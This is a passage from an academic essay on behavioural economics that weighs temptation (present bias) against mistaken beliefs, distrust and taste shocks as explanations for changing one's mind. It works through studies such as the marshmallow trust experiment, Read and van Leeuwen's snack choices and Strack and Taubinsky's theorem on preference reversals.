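Quitting halfway makes no such sense if the delay is fixed and known. The beta-delta model does not explain it either. With a beta of 0.7, the person compares an immediate reward worth 6 with a later one discounted to 7, and this comparison stays the same throughout while the remaining wait gets shorter. Someone who gives up during a known delay must have changed in some other way, perhaps by wanting the smaller reward more the longer they looked at it.

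*Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes* (McGuire and Kable, 2011) reports an earlier experiment that tested whether people learn from experience how long to wait. McGuire and Kable recruited 40 adults in a New Jersey shopping mall to play a ten-minute computer game. A yellow light stayed on for a random time, and a player who waited until it went out got 15 cents. At any moment before then, the player could take 1 cent and move on to a new light, which appeared after two seconds.

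For half the players, every delay between 0 and 12 seconds was equally likely. Their best strategy was to always wait, which would earn about $11.25. For the other half, delays were heavy-tailed. A quarter were shorter than 0.8 seconds, half were shorter than 3.6, and some lasted up to 90. These players could also earn about $11.25, but only by giving up after roughly two seconds and so abandoning more than half of the lights. Always waiting would have earned them about $6.

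Nobody told the players about the delays, but the two groups began to behave differently within about a minute. On a scale where 11 means always waiting at least 11 seconds, the median score was 9.7 with evenly spread delays and 3.3 with heavy-tailed ones. Even when McGuire and Kable counted only trials in which a player waited at least a second, the heavy-tailed group gave up much sooner. In the group with evenly spread delays, all but three players almost never quit once they had started waiting.

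Repeated quitting is therefore weaker evidence of temptation than it seems. In the heavy-tailed game, starting to wait and then giving up time after time was the best strategy, and experience moved players towards it, even though it looks like the behaviour of a naive person who never learns. A naive person would expect to wait to the end, while someone following the best strategy would expect to quit if nothing happened soon. McGuire and Kable did not ask players what they expected, but they recommended that later work measure beliefs about timing directly.

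The game had no cigarettes or marshmallows, so it shows that people can look impatient without being tempted. It does not show how often this happens in ordinary life. Several players in the heavy-tailed group also waited much too long, which is not what we would expect from temptation. The group's median earnings were only $7.29. A later experiment, *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, again found that timing had a large effect, with people quitting at about four times the rate when delays were heavy-tailed. Caloric drinks had a smaller effect, raising the rate of quitting by about a quarter when delays were evenly spread.

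In a talk with the same title as the 2013 paper, Kable applied the argument to people who give up diets, relapse into smoking or join a gym and rarely go. The argument fits a dieter who has lost no weight after a month and concludes that results are a long way off better than it fits Ana, who knows when the benefit of her visit will come and is put off by the effort. Breig and colleagues' procrastination experiment is closer to her case, since it concerns people's mistaken beliefs about later demands on their time.

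### Whether the reward will come at all

People may also doubt that a promised reward will arrive. In the marshmallow task, a child can eat one marshmallow now or get two by waiting alone until an adult returns. Psychologists have often treated waiting time as a measure of self-control, partly because children who waited longer later scored higher on the SAT, the American college admissions test. Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013), in *Rational snacking*, suspected that it also measured trust. A child who is used to broken promises and stolen possessions has good reason to eat the marshmallow at once.

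They randomly assigned 28 children, aged three and a half to almost six, to a reliable or an unreliable adult. Each child first did an art project, for which the adult offered a jar of worn crayons right away or better supplies if the child waited. She later made a similar offer with stickers. Every child waited both times, because the crayon jar was hard to open and, during the second wait, the children were too busy drawing to examine the sticker. The reliable adult came back with what she had promised. The unreliable adult came back empty-handed, apologised and said she had made a mistake. Then the same adult offered the marshmallow and left for up to 15 minutes.

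Children with the reliable adult waited 12 minutes on average, and nine of the 14 lasted the full 15. Children with the unreliable adult waited 3 minutes on average, and only one of the 14 lasted the full 15. Children in earlier studies, who had no such experience beforehand, waited about 6 minutes. The two groups smiled and fidgeted about equally at the start of the wait, so a difference in mood probably doesn't explain the result.

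Trust can matter more to a tempted child, so Kidd and colleagues go too far when they argue that the adult's reliability should have made no difference if self-control were the main cause of differences in waiting. Suppose a child believes with probability p that the second marshmallow will come. If it doesn't, the child still has the first, so waiting is worth β × (1 + p) marshmallows, compared with 1 for eating now. With a β of 0.6, waiting is worth 1.14 when p is 0.9 but only 0.9 when p is 0.5, so the child stops waiting when trust falls. A child with a β of 1 would wait in both cases, unless waiting was unpleasant or someone might take the first marshmallow.

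The experiment is therefore good evidence that beliefs affect how long children wait, but it is compatible with every child also being tempted. Kidd and colleagues accept that self-control matters. They conclude, more cautiously, that it is premature to attribute most of the variation in waiting to self-control, and this claim is easier to defend.

Later work supports the role of trust. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, children waited an average of 734 seconds at baseline. After failed commitments, they waited 535 seconds if the outcomes had been negative and 394 if the outcomes had been positive. Disappointment alone doesn't easily explain the shorter wait after positive outcomes. But four-year-olds also waited about three minutes longer than three-year-olds, which could reflect growing self-control. *Does promising facilitate children's delay of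 gratification in interdependent contexts?* found that five- and six-year-olds waited longer when a partner had promised to wait too than when the partner sounded unsure.

Adults who doubt a promise can make choices that look like present bias. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone (2026) reviews the economic argument for this in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*. For example, suppose a company owes someone money and is equally likely to be safe or shaky. If safe, it never fails; if shaky, it has a 50% chance of failing each year. Its chance of surviving is 0.75 for one year, 0.625 for two years and 0.5625 for three.

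- Offered $100 now or $130 in a year, the person compares 100 with 0.75 × 130 = 97.5 and takes the $100.
- Offered $100 in two years or $130 in three, they compare 62.5 with 73.1 and choose the $130.

Someone with present bias could make the same pair of choices. But when the two years are up, a person who is only worried about the company should keep to the second choice. If the company has survived, it is 80 percent likely to be safe and 90 percent likely to survive another year, so the $130 is worth $117. A present-biased person may switch to the $100. Following one person through time can therefore distinguish doubt from temptation in a way that comparing choices over near and distant dates cannot.

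Cofone tried to separate temptation from mistaken belief by testing whether people would pay to fix a choice early or to keep it open. The 357 participants could have a $7 Starbucks voucher if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher if they kept these private. They could choose at once or a week later, with more information about the website. When neither option had a cost, 22 percent postponed. This fell to 14.4 percent when postponing cost $1 and rose to 61 percent when choosing early cost $1, though 10 percent still paid to choose the private voucher early.

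Cofone concludes that uncertainty, rather than temptation, mainly explains why people who value privacy give their data away, but the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The first two percentages represent only 17 and 12 people, and the large shift towards postponing may simply reflect the extra dollar participants were paid to postpone. The vouchers also arrived a week after the second choice, so neither choice offered much immediate reward to tempt participants.

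### When temptation changes the judgement

Holton's account makes it harder to tell temptation from mistaken belief, because temptation can itself produce a false belief. Liberman quotes his claim in *Reconsidering Resolutions* that "as a matter of empirical fact, temptation normally induces judgment shift". A smoker who has resolved to quit may want a cigarette, come to believe that one more will do no harm, and smoke it. Holton therefore suggests treating weakness of will as a failure to persist in one's resolutions. On that definition, the smoker is weak-willed even though he is doing what seems best to him at the time, as Socrates said people always do.

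Holton's evidence comes from the psychologists Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller, who let children have one sweet immediately or wait for another they liked more. When the two were close in value, strongly tempted children tended to lower their opinion of the one they had preferred. Learning is an unlikely explanation, since waiting might teach a child that waiting is dull but not that a sweet is worse than it seemed. However, liking a sweet less is not quite the same as changing one's mind about what it is best to do, and the result concerns options that were nearly equal. It therefore better supports the claim that temptation sometimes shifts judgement than the claim that it normally does.

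When judgement shift occurs, temptation works through a false belief. Correcting the smoker's belief may do little good if the craving soon leads to another excuse. In *We don't torture*, Holton (2017) argues that moral resolutions can help people overcome the rationalisations that temptation brings.

Even so, an observer can look at when the belief changed and whether it became more or less accurate. Two more versions of Ana also plan to go to the gym and then skip it. One persuades herself on Friday, with the sofa in view, that going would take 11. The other reads a false warning on Thursday and expects 11 from then on.

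| | Expects on Monday | Expects on Friday | True effort | Thinks on Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted, judgement unchanged | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Mistaken, corrected by Friday | 8 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Tempted, judgement shifted | 8 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Misled on Thursday | 8 | 11 | 8 | 11 |

Between Monday and Friday, mistaken Ana's estimate becomes more accurate, while the estimate of the Ana whose judgement shifts becomes less accurate. An observer could check this by getting Ana to go to the gym on some Fridays anyway and asking how hard it was. Misled Ana also becomes less accurate, but she changes her estimate when she reads the warning, a day before she has to decide, and keeps the new one until someone corrects her. The Ana whose judgement shifts changes her estimate only when the choice is near. We would expect her to change it back once the chance to go has passed, although she may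 hold on to it as an excuse for skipping the gym.

This method works best for beliefs that an observer can check, such as how tiring a visit is or whether an adult keeps promises. An observer can't independently measure how good a sweet is, and can see only that a child's opinion of it fell during temptation and perhaps recovered afterwards. A taste shock can follow the same course, since hunger also comes and goes, which is one reason Read and van Leeuwen took hunger into account in their experiment on snack choices.

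## The view that choices must be supplemented with other data

A record of Ana's gym visits does not show what she expects on Monday or what she expects on Friday, so anyone who wants to compare the two has to ask her. Inverse planning tries to avoid such questions by observing people in more situations. Several economists and computer scientists argue that this cannot work in general, because even a complete record of what a person does not establish why they did it. They conclude that an observer also needs either assumptions from elsewhere or a different kind of data.

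### Splitting behaviour into wants and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the most general form of the argument. They model a person as a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's good sense, biases and false beliefs. The observer sees only the behaviour, but sees all of it, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so watching for longer would add nothing.

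Their first theorem is that any behaviour fits any reward function. The proof takes one line, since we can always choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is. If Ana plans a visit on Monday and skips it on Friday, there are at least six ways to split her behaviour into a planner and a reward function.

| How she plans | What she wants | Was the visit worth making? |
|---|---|---|
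| Gives later things a weight of 0.7 | To avoid an effort of 8 and get a benefit of 10 | Yes |
| Expects an effort of 8 until Friday corrects her | To avoid an effort of 11 and get a benefit of 10 | No |
| Does whatever is most rewarding at that moment | To plan on Mondays and skip on Fridays | No |
| Follows this routine whatever she wants | Nothing | It makes no difference |
| Does whatever is least rewarding at that moment | The opposite of everything she does | Yes |
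| Weighs things like tempted Ana, then picks the worst option | An effort she enjoys at 8, without a later harm of 10 | No |

The first two rows describe tempted Ana and mistaken Ana. The other four fit her choices just as well, though nobody would believe them. In the last row, Ana chooses whichever option looks worse. On Monday, going looks worth 0.7 × (8 − 10) = −1.4, which is worse than staying at home, so she plans to go. On Friday, going looks worth 8 − 7 = 1, which is better than staying at home, so she stays.

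Preferring the simplest explanation does not identify the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Every pair that fits must reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour alone. The third, fourth and fifth rows add only a few instructions to that description, so they are among the simplest pairs. The last row is the first with two signs reversed, so simplicity cannot distinguish what tempted Ana wants from its exact opposite.

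Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the believable pairs are much longer. A believable account has to record which parts of the behaviour are errors and how large the errors are, and people disagree about this across cultures and even contradict themselves when the order of the questions changes. If they are right, favouring simpler accounts counts against the true one. Under the usual rule, each extra bit of program halves the initial probability, so an account 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely. The result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true pair is a single symbol.

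Yet people judge each other's wants and weaknesses all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what behaviour is roughly sensible, and which do not come from observation alone. An observer who assumes that people do not systematically pursue the opposite of what they want can drop the last two rows. Evans and colleagues made this assumption by considering only walkers who were trying, however imperfectly, to reach food they liked. The theorem is therefore compatible with inverse planning, but it means that part of every conclusion comes from the assumptions, and a wrong assumption can produce a confident wrong answer.

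Ruling out the absurd rows still leaves the two Anas. An observer might choose between them by assuming that anyone who has gone to the gym for a year knows how tiring Fridays are. This assumption is an ordinary claim about psychology that could be false of Ana, and the observer could check it by asking her.

### What behaviour reveals about a known discounter

Suppose the observer assumes that temptation is the cause, and even knows exactly how the person discounts and whether they are naive. Skalse and Abate show that the behaviour then reveals how much better or worse each option looks than the alternatives at the moment of choice. With the noise parameter at 1, someone to whom exercising looks 1 worse than going home will exercise 27 percent of the time, so the observer can infer the difference of −1 from that frequency.

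But as with the two naive gym members, very different wants can produce the same −1, so we cannot infer from it what the person would do without temptation. Economists call this partial identification, meaning that the data rule out many explanations but leave more than one. The same problem arises with other kinds of planner, such as someone who looks only a few steps ahead.

### Waiting until the last day

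Finishing a task just before its deadline can have explanations other than present bias, though some researchers have treated it as a sign of that bias. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, point out that a task is more burdensome on some days than on others, so someone who waits may be sensibly hoping for an easier day.

Temptation and mistaken belief can predict the same choices. Suppose two people each have two days to pay a parking fine, and each faces a penalty of 10 on the third day if they have not paid. Half of all days are easy for paying, a quarter are middling and a quarter are bad. Delta is 1.

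| | No present bias | Beta of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hassle on an easy, middling or bad day | 2, 8 or 12 | 1, 3 or 12 |
| Penalty as it looks on the second day | 10 | 5 |
| Chance of paying on the second day, if still unpaid | 75% (easy or middling) | 75% (easy or middling) |
| Cost of waiting as it looks on the first day | ½ × 2 + ¼ × 8 + ¼ × 10 = 5.5 | 0.5 × (½ × 1 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 10) = 1.9 |
| Chance of paying on the first day | 50% (easy only) | 50% (easy only) |

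Whether the tempted person is naive or aware makes no difference here, because both expect to pay on easy and middling second days. All three people therefore produce the same record. But on a middling first day the tempted person ought to pay, because without the bias, paying costs 3 and waiting costs 3.75 on average. The person with no present bias is right to wait, because paying would cost 8 and waiting costs 5.5.

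Heidhues and Strack prove that people in their model never become less likely to finish as the deadline approaches. They also prove the converse: for any such pattern and almost any beta and delta, some distribution of daily costs makes them fit, whether the person is fully aware or fully naive. This is true even though the costs come from the same distribution every day and the analyst knows the exact probability of finishing on each day. The model also assumes that the person knows the distribution of costs, which excludes false beliefs about circumstances. Allowing such beliefs would add more explanations.

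In practice, analysts assume a particular shape for the distribution of costs, and that assumption can determine their estimates. Heidhues and Strack simulated a person with no present bias, five days to finish a task and payoffs spread evenly over a range. They gave the analyst the right delta and the right mean and variance of the payoffs, but the wrong shape. Across four standard shapes, the estimates of beta ran from 0.56 to 0.82, although the true value was 1. The normal distribution fitted so closely that the analyst would have had no sign of the error. In a variant where the person was naive with a beta of 0.9, the estimates eventually moved further from the truth as the number of days grew.

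They propose also asking people how much they would pay at the end of each day to keep the task open or, with a tax return, to have someone else file it at once. If people wait because they hope for an easier day, the value of waiting should fall quickly as the chances run out. If they wait because of temptation, it should fall more slowly. These answers help, but it takes many days of them to estimate beta precisely. In the same example, with delta known to be 1, five days of answers are compatible with any beta from 0.82 to 1.28. Twenty days narrow the range to a tight one, but only if the analyst already knows delta.

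Heidhues and Strack limit their conclusion to tasks with deadlines, and other kinds of choice can reveal more. Revealed-preference tests, for example, don't assume a shape for the utility function. They check whether any utility function could make a person's choices fit a given model. Echenique and colleagues have such a test for spending at different dates, and Dziewulski has one for choices among delayed rewards. These tests can reject a model. No constant rate of discounting can explain why someone who trusts the payments takes $100 now over $130 in a year but prefers $130 in three years to $100 in two. Passing a test is much weaker evidence, because other models may fit the same choices. That pair of choices fits present bias, but it also fits the earlier example of worry about a shaky company. Strack and Taubinsky have a related theorem about experiments in which people revise an earlier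 choice.

### Asking people what they expect

If choices reflect both wants and beliefs, an obvious step is to measure the beliefs. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, made this case to economists, who had usually assumed that people's expectations were correct and inferred their preferences from their choices. Manski thought this assumption often implausible "in the extreme". A teenager deciding whether to go to college has to estimate what a degree will earn them, and labour economists with far more data disagree about that. An analyst who gets these expectations wrong can badly misread people's preferences. For example, if young people ignore their own ability when estimating the returns to schooling, an analyst who assumes they take it into account may conclude that they don't care about the returns at all.

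Manski's clearest example is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters had taken as evidence that proposers care about fairness. Manski considers two kinds of proposer, one who wants as much money as possible and one who values both players' payoffs equally. He gives each three possible beliefs about the other player. With $12 to divide, their best offers are as follows.

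| Belief about the chance of acceptance | Chance that an offer of $3 succeeds | Self-interested proposer offers | Fair-minded proposer offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for nothing to 100% for half | 75% | $3 | $6 |
| Rises from 0% for nothing to 100% for half | 33% | $6 | $6 |
| Rises from 0% for nothing to 100% for everything | 25% | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer half ($6), so an even offer reveals little about what a proposer wants. If the experimenter also asks how likely a $3 offer is to succeed, a proposer who offers $6 and answers 75 percent must be fair-minded, while one who answers 25 percent must be self-interested. An answer of 33 percent doesn't distinguish the two, because both would offer $6. Measuring a belief therefore helps when people who share it would act differently depending on what they want.

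Manski recommends asking people for probabilities, which are on a common scale and which researchers can later compare with what happened. Researchers had by then been doing this in surveys for about a decade, asking about losing a job, becoming a victim of crime and future pension benefits. Some questions are about the world, and others are about the person's own later choices. Ana would need to be asked both kinds, because she could be right about "How tiring will Friday be?" and wrong about "Will you go?", or the reverse.

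### Wanted, predicted and actual work

The transcription experiment by Augenblick and Rabin put questions about people's own later choices alongside the choices themselves. At each wage it can yield three numbers: the tasks participants want to do on a later date, the tasks they predict they will choose when the date comes, and the tasks they then choose. Pay always arrived after the work. In advance both pay and work lie in the future, so beta cancels out. On the day the work is immediate and only the pay is marked down. People keep adding tasks until the last one is just worth doing, which gives three conditions:

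wanted: wage = unpleasantness of the last task

predicted: β̂ × wage = unpleasantness of the last task

chosen on the day: β × wage = unpleasantness of the last task

Suppose the wage for a task is worth 25 and the last of e tasks has an unpleasantness of e²/100. In advance, a participant with a beta of 0.81 wants to do 50 tasks, because 50²/100 = 25. On the day they choose 45, because 45²/100 = 20.25, which is 0.81 × 25. An aware participant predicts 45 and a naive one predicts 50. A beta near 0.8 can reduce work by only a tenth, as it did in the experiment, because each task is more unpleasant than the one before. Doing a tenth fewer tasks therefore makes the last one about a fifth less unpleasant.

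Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, report main estimates from their experiment of 0.81 to 0.84 for beta, depending on the specification, and 1.00 to 1.01 for perceived beta, which is not statistically distinguishable from complete naivety. On average, participants predicted that they would do about as much work as they had wanted to do, but they did less. The individual estimates are consistent with slight awareness of the bias, and people with a stronger bias tended to expect a stronger one, though the correlation was only about 0.25.

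If accurate predictions earn a bonus, a participant who expects to be tempted could deliberately predict a lot of work so that the bonus would push them to do it, and would then look naive. Augenblick and Rabin varied the size of the bonus at random and found no sign that it affected either predictions or later choices. They also reminded participants of their predictions before the final decision, which may have encouraged people to stick to them and so hidden some of the temptation.

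Cerrone and colleagues ran a shorter version online over three days and found more awareness. Their 80 participants chose 14 percent fewer tasks for the same day than for a later one, and predicted a difference of about 10 percent. The estimates were 0.70 to 0.79 for beta and 0.80 to 0.88 for perceived beta. But the 95 percent intervals for perceived beta include both full awareness and complete naivety, so the two experiments may not disagree.

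If the two studies do disagree, the reason is probably not that Augenblick and Rabin had to assume people are equally biased about work and money, an assumption the newer design by Cerrone and colleagues avoids. When Cerrone and colleagues imposed that assumption on their own data, they estimated beta at 0.71 and perceived beta at 0.74, which makes participants look more aware of their bias. A more likely reason is that participants in the newer experiment predicted their choices only one day ahead. People can predict how busy or tired they will be tomorrow better than they can for a day some weeks off.

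### Wrong about oneself or wrong about the task

This matters because a wrong prediction need not come from naivety. A third participant has no present bias but thinks the last of e tasks has an unpleasantness of e²/100, when it is really e²/81. They want to do 50 tasks and predict that they will, but on the day they choose 45, because the 45th task is as unpleasant as they expected the 50th to be (45²/81 = 50²/100 = 25).

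| | Wants | Predicts | Does | Are the tasks as unpleasant as expected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted and naive | 50 | 50 | 45 | Yes |
| Tempted and aware | 50 | 45 | 45 | Yes |
| Wrong about the tasks | 50 | 50 | 45 | No |

The first and third participants give the same three numbers, so the gap between prediction and action cannot distinguish them. *Times Are Changing* (2022) treats errors about one's own time preferences and errors about what things will be worth as independent, and a person could easily make both. Cerrone and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires participants to know how burdensome the work will be, so they gave everyone practice tasks. Practice teaches people what transcription is like, but not what else they will have to do on the day they do the work.

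The older experiment contains direct evidence that people misjudge future work. Participants wanted 4 to 12 percent fewer tasks when they had just finished some than when they had not yet started. Augenblick and Rabin attribute this to projection bias, the tendency to expect one's present state to last. A rested person who plans next week's work may imagine still being rested when doing it. The effect is about as large as the 10 to 12 percent drop they attribute to temptation, so an analyst cannot safely ignore misjudgement.

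Comparing what people want with what they predict avoids much of this difficulty, because they report both at the same time and with the same beliefs. If Ana misjudged Friday's effort, the mistake would affect both her answers in the same way, so it cannot explain why she wants to go but predicts that she won't. Such a gap is therefore evidence that a person expects to be tempted.

The question about wants needs careful wording, though. Suppose Ana knows that a visit takes 6 on half of all Fridays, 8 on a quarter and 11 on a quarter. If asked whether she wants to go on a given Friday, she says yes, because the average is 7.75 and the benefit is 10. If asked how likely she is to go, she says 75 percent, because she will sensibly stay at home when it takes 11. Her answers differ even though she has no temptation. It is better to ask on what share of Fridays she would like to go, given what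 the visit takes each time. Without temptation, the share she would like and the share she predicts are both 75 percent. With a beta of 0.7 and full awareness of her temptation, she would still like to go on 75 percent of Fridays but predicts 50 percent, because she will also skip the visits that take 8.

What people want should also be something they would make a real sacrifice to get. Cerrone and colleagues criticise a survey that compared people's ideal, expected and actual weight a year later, because someone who expects to miss their ideal weight may not care enough about it to diet. The transcription experiments are more convincing because participants had to do the work they chose in advance if a random draw selected that decision.

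A gap between what people want to do and what they predict they will do appears only if they foresee their temptation, and few participants in the longer experiment seem to have done so. Demand for commitment also misses temptation that people don't foresee. It has other problems as a measure, since Carrera and colleagues found that making people more aware of their temptation can reduce their demand for commitment. When people don't foresee their temptation, an observer has to ask what they expect the task and the day to be like, and ask again once they know.

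## Changes of mind as an option comes near

Most experiments on temptation use a revision design. Researchers record a choice made in advance, let the person revise it when the time comes, and see which way the revisions go. They do not ask people what they expect. Researchers have long treated a consistent shift towards the more immediately enjoyable option as the mark of temptation.

In the standard example, Read and van Leeuwen (1998, *Predicting Hunger*) offered free snacks to 200 employees in Amsterdam, who did not know they were in an experiment. Each person chose fruit or something less healthy, such as a chocolate bar or crisps, for delivery a week later. When the researchers returned, they told people they could have whichever snack they liked. About 50 percent had chosen fruit in advance, but about 20 percent took it on the day. Roughly 70 of the 99 people who had planned on fruit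 switched to an unhealthy snack, while about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit.

Present bias predicts this pattern. In Read and van Leeuwen's example, beta is 0.5. The healthy option brings 25 units of well-being at once and 200 later, while the unhealthy one brings 100 at once and 100 later.

| | Healthy | Unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| Value when choosing in advance | 0.5 × (25 + 200) = 112.5 | 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100 |
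| Value when choosing on the spot | 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 | 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150 |

Unpredictable changes in appetite seemed unlikely to explain the switches, because they should make people switch in both directions. Nearly all the switches went one way, so temptation seemed to be the only remaining explanation.

### Hunger in the snack experiment

Read and van Leeuwen knew that people might misjudge how hungry they would be, so they visited some people just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, which gave four groups of 50. The last column below follows from the switching rates they report.

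| Hungry when choosing ahead | Hungry on the day | Chose fruit ahead | Took fruit on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 22% | 8% |
| No | Yes | 44% | 12% |
| Yes | No | 56% | 18% |
| No | No | 74% | 30% |

People misjudged how hungry they would be. The first two groups chose for the same time of day, but the second group, who had just eaten lunch, were twice as likely to choose fruit as the first, who were hungry. Later, the share of the second group taking fruit fell by 32 points. If they had chosen as the hungry group did, that share would have started 22 points lower, so a false belief about their future hunger could explain about two-thirds of the fall.

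The first and last groups are better evidence of temptation. These people were about as hungry when they planned as when they ate, so they could predict their later wishes from their current ones, yet they still switched towards unhealthy snacks. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers know exactly how strong the craving is but ask their future selves for restraint they will not show now. However, even if two groups are equally hungry on average, individuals may not know a week ahead how they will feel on a particular afternoon.

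### Near and far choices made on one day

Researchers also use the term "preference reversal" when the choices a person makes on a single day differ between the near future and the far future.

| Question | Date of the choice | Smaller reward | Larger reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 March | $100 on 1 March | $110 on 8 March |
| B | 1 March | $100 on 29 March | $110 on 5 April |
| C | 29 March | $100 on 29 March | $110 on 5 April |

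A person who takes the $100 in A and the $110 in B treats near and far rewards differently, but has not changed their mind. They change their mind only if they take the $110 in B and the $100 in C. Someone who worries that a company may fail can treat near and far rewards differently without changing their mind, as in the earlier example of the $100 and $130 payments.

Many studies observe only choices like A and B. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995), Kirby and Herrnstein varied the delays to two rewards, and 34 of 36 people switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as both delays shortened. We can conclude from this that people will abandon their plans only if we assume that they would answer A and C alike, meaning that their preference for money now over money next week stays the same from one month to the next.

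In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) tested that assumption with experiments that separate the three comparisons. At least half of the subjects were consistent over time, meaning they gave the same answer to questions such as B and C. A quarter of these still answered A and B differently. Among those who changed their minds, about half had answered A and B alike, so their answers to A and C must have differed. A fixed present bias cannot produce that pattern, because A and C offer the same amounts at the same delays. Halevy concludes that the results challenge the view that present bias is the main source of inconsistent choices. The results show that choices made on one day are a poor guide to who will later change their mind, though this may not hold for food or effort, since the rewards were money.

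In *Choice reversal without temptation*, Casari and Dragone (2015) recorded people's plans and followed them over several dates. They found many reversals together with a demand for flexibility, which makes sense if people expect to learn something before the time comes. They conclude that present bias and impatience are not the only influences on such choices.

### How a consistent person can keep switching

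Following people through time is therefore an improvement, but even a strong drift in one direction need not come from temptation. In *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (working paper 2021, journal version 2026), Strack and Taubinsky show that taste shocks, such as changes in appetite, can also explain it.

Suppose that on four days out of five a person would enjoy an unhealthy snack slightly more than a healthy one, by 1 unit. On the fifth day they feel overfull and crave something light, so the unhealthy snack is worse by 5. A week ahead they do not know which kind of day it will be, and the average advantage of the unhealthy snack is

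0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2

This person sensibly plans on the healthy snack. On the day, they know how they feel, and 80 percent of the time they switch. They have no present bias, and their beliefs about the probabilities are correct. When planning, they considered how much better each snack might be, but a record of switches shows only how often each one was better.

Strack and Taubinsky use the same person to reproduce the Amsterdam results. They assume that 38 percent of a population is uncertain in this way and that the other 62 percent already know how they will feel. In advance, all of the uncertain people and a fifth of the others choose the healthy snack, about 50 percent of the population (0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2). On the day, only the overfull choose it, and they are 20 percent of the population. About 30 percent of the population (0.38 × 0.8) switch to the unhealthy snack, and nobody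 switches the other way.

Holding these people to their plans would harm them. On four days out of five they would lose 1 unit of enjoyment, and on the fifth they would have kept the healthy snack anyway.

The explanation also works for the people who were not hungry on either occasion. Of the 37 who planned on fruit, 23 switched to the unhealthy snack and 14 did not. If all 37 faced the same uncertainty a week ahead, their plan was consistent as long as the 14 preferred fruit, on average, more than about 1.6 times as strongly as the 23 preferred the unhealthy snack, which does not seem far-fetched.

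### What it would take to refute consistency

Strack and Taubinsky's main theorem shows how extreme the data would have to be to rule out such explanations. It applies to options that lie along a line, such as how much of a job to do today, when preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when a person has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. A choice between two snacks always meets this condition.

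Suppose an analyst knows how a person ranks all the options in advance and exactly how often the person has each possible ranking later. By the theorem, a consistent person with correct expectations could have produced these data unless, for some pair of options, the person prefers one in advance and is certain to prefer the other later. Someone who plans to do half the work tonight and does less every time is inconsistent. But if they do less nineteen times in twenty and more the other time, some set of taste shocks would make their behaviour consistent.

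When the analyst sees only part of the advance ranking, a contradiction can also involve several options. Suppose a person in advance prefers working 4 hours to 2, and 1 hour to 3, but later always prefers 2 hours to 1, and 3 hours to 4. No single pair is reversed, but the preferences form a cycle, with 4 preferred to 2, 2 to 1, 1 to 3, and 3 to 4. For options that do not lie along a line, such as different foods, Strack and Taubinsky have a more general test that compares lotteries over the options. It can occasionally detect an inconsistency even when no pair is certain to have been reversed.

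Strack and Taubinsky know of no revision experiment whose data contain a certain reversal or a circle of this kind. They therefore conclude that revision designs need stronger assumptions than researchers had realized.

The theorem concerns what is possible, though, and some of the possible explanations are very unlikely. If a person switches with probability p, their preference on days when they keep to the plan must be more than p/(1 − p) times as strong as on days when they switch. At a switching rate of 80 percent, the factor is 4, and it is easy to believe that eating chocolate when overfull is four times as bad as missing it on an ordinary day. At 99 percent, the factor is 99, which is much harder to believe about snacks. A very high rate of switching proves nothing by itself, but an observer who is willing to assume some limit on the strength of taste shocks can still learn from it.

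### One set of choices, many values of beta

Many revision experiments aim to measure temptation as well as detect it, and the assumptions matter even more for measurement. Strack and Taubinsky construct an example, similar to experiments on tedious work, in which a person has to divide one unit of work between two evenings. In advance, they choose an even split. When asked again on the first evening, they choose to do 45 percent of the work that evening on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

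The cost of doing a share x of the work is xᵞ, multiplied by a number for how burdensome work is that evening. If the person chooses x on the first evening to keep the total cost as low as possible, then

(x ÷ (1 − x))ᵞ⁻¹ = β × (expected burden of the second evening ÷ expected burden of the first)

The same equation holds in advance, but without β, so the even split shows that the person expected the two evenings to be equally burdensome. If later news about the evenings balances out, β is 45 ÷ 55 = 0.82 when γ is 2, and 0.82² = 0.67 when γ is 3. Researchers have usually estimated β this way.

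But news need not balance out. Suppose γ is 2, β is 1 and the first evening has a known burden of 2. The second will have a burden of 1 or 3, with equal probability, and the person finds out which on the first evening. In advance they split the work evenly, because the average burden is 2 on both evenings. If the second evening's burden is 1, they do a third of the work on the first evening, and if it is 3, they do 60 percent. On average they do 47 percent. An analyst who assumed balanced news would wrongly infer a small present bias, even though β is 1.

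In their supplement, Strack and Taubinsky work out how β depends on what the person learns and when. Their results for the cases below fit one formula:

log β = (γ − 1) × m + c × (γ − 1)² × v ÷ 2

Here m and v are the mean and variance of log(x ÷ (1 − x)), about −0.2 and 0.25 in this example. The number c depends on the kind of news the person receives.

| What the person learns between the plan and the revision | c | β if γ is 2 | β if γ is 3 |
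|---|---|---|---|
| Equally much about each evening | 0 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Only how hard the second evening will be | 1 | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Only how hard the first evening is | −1 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
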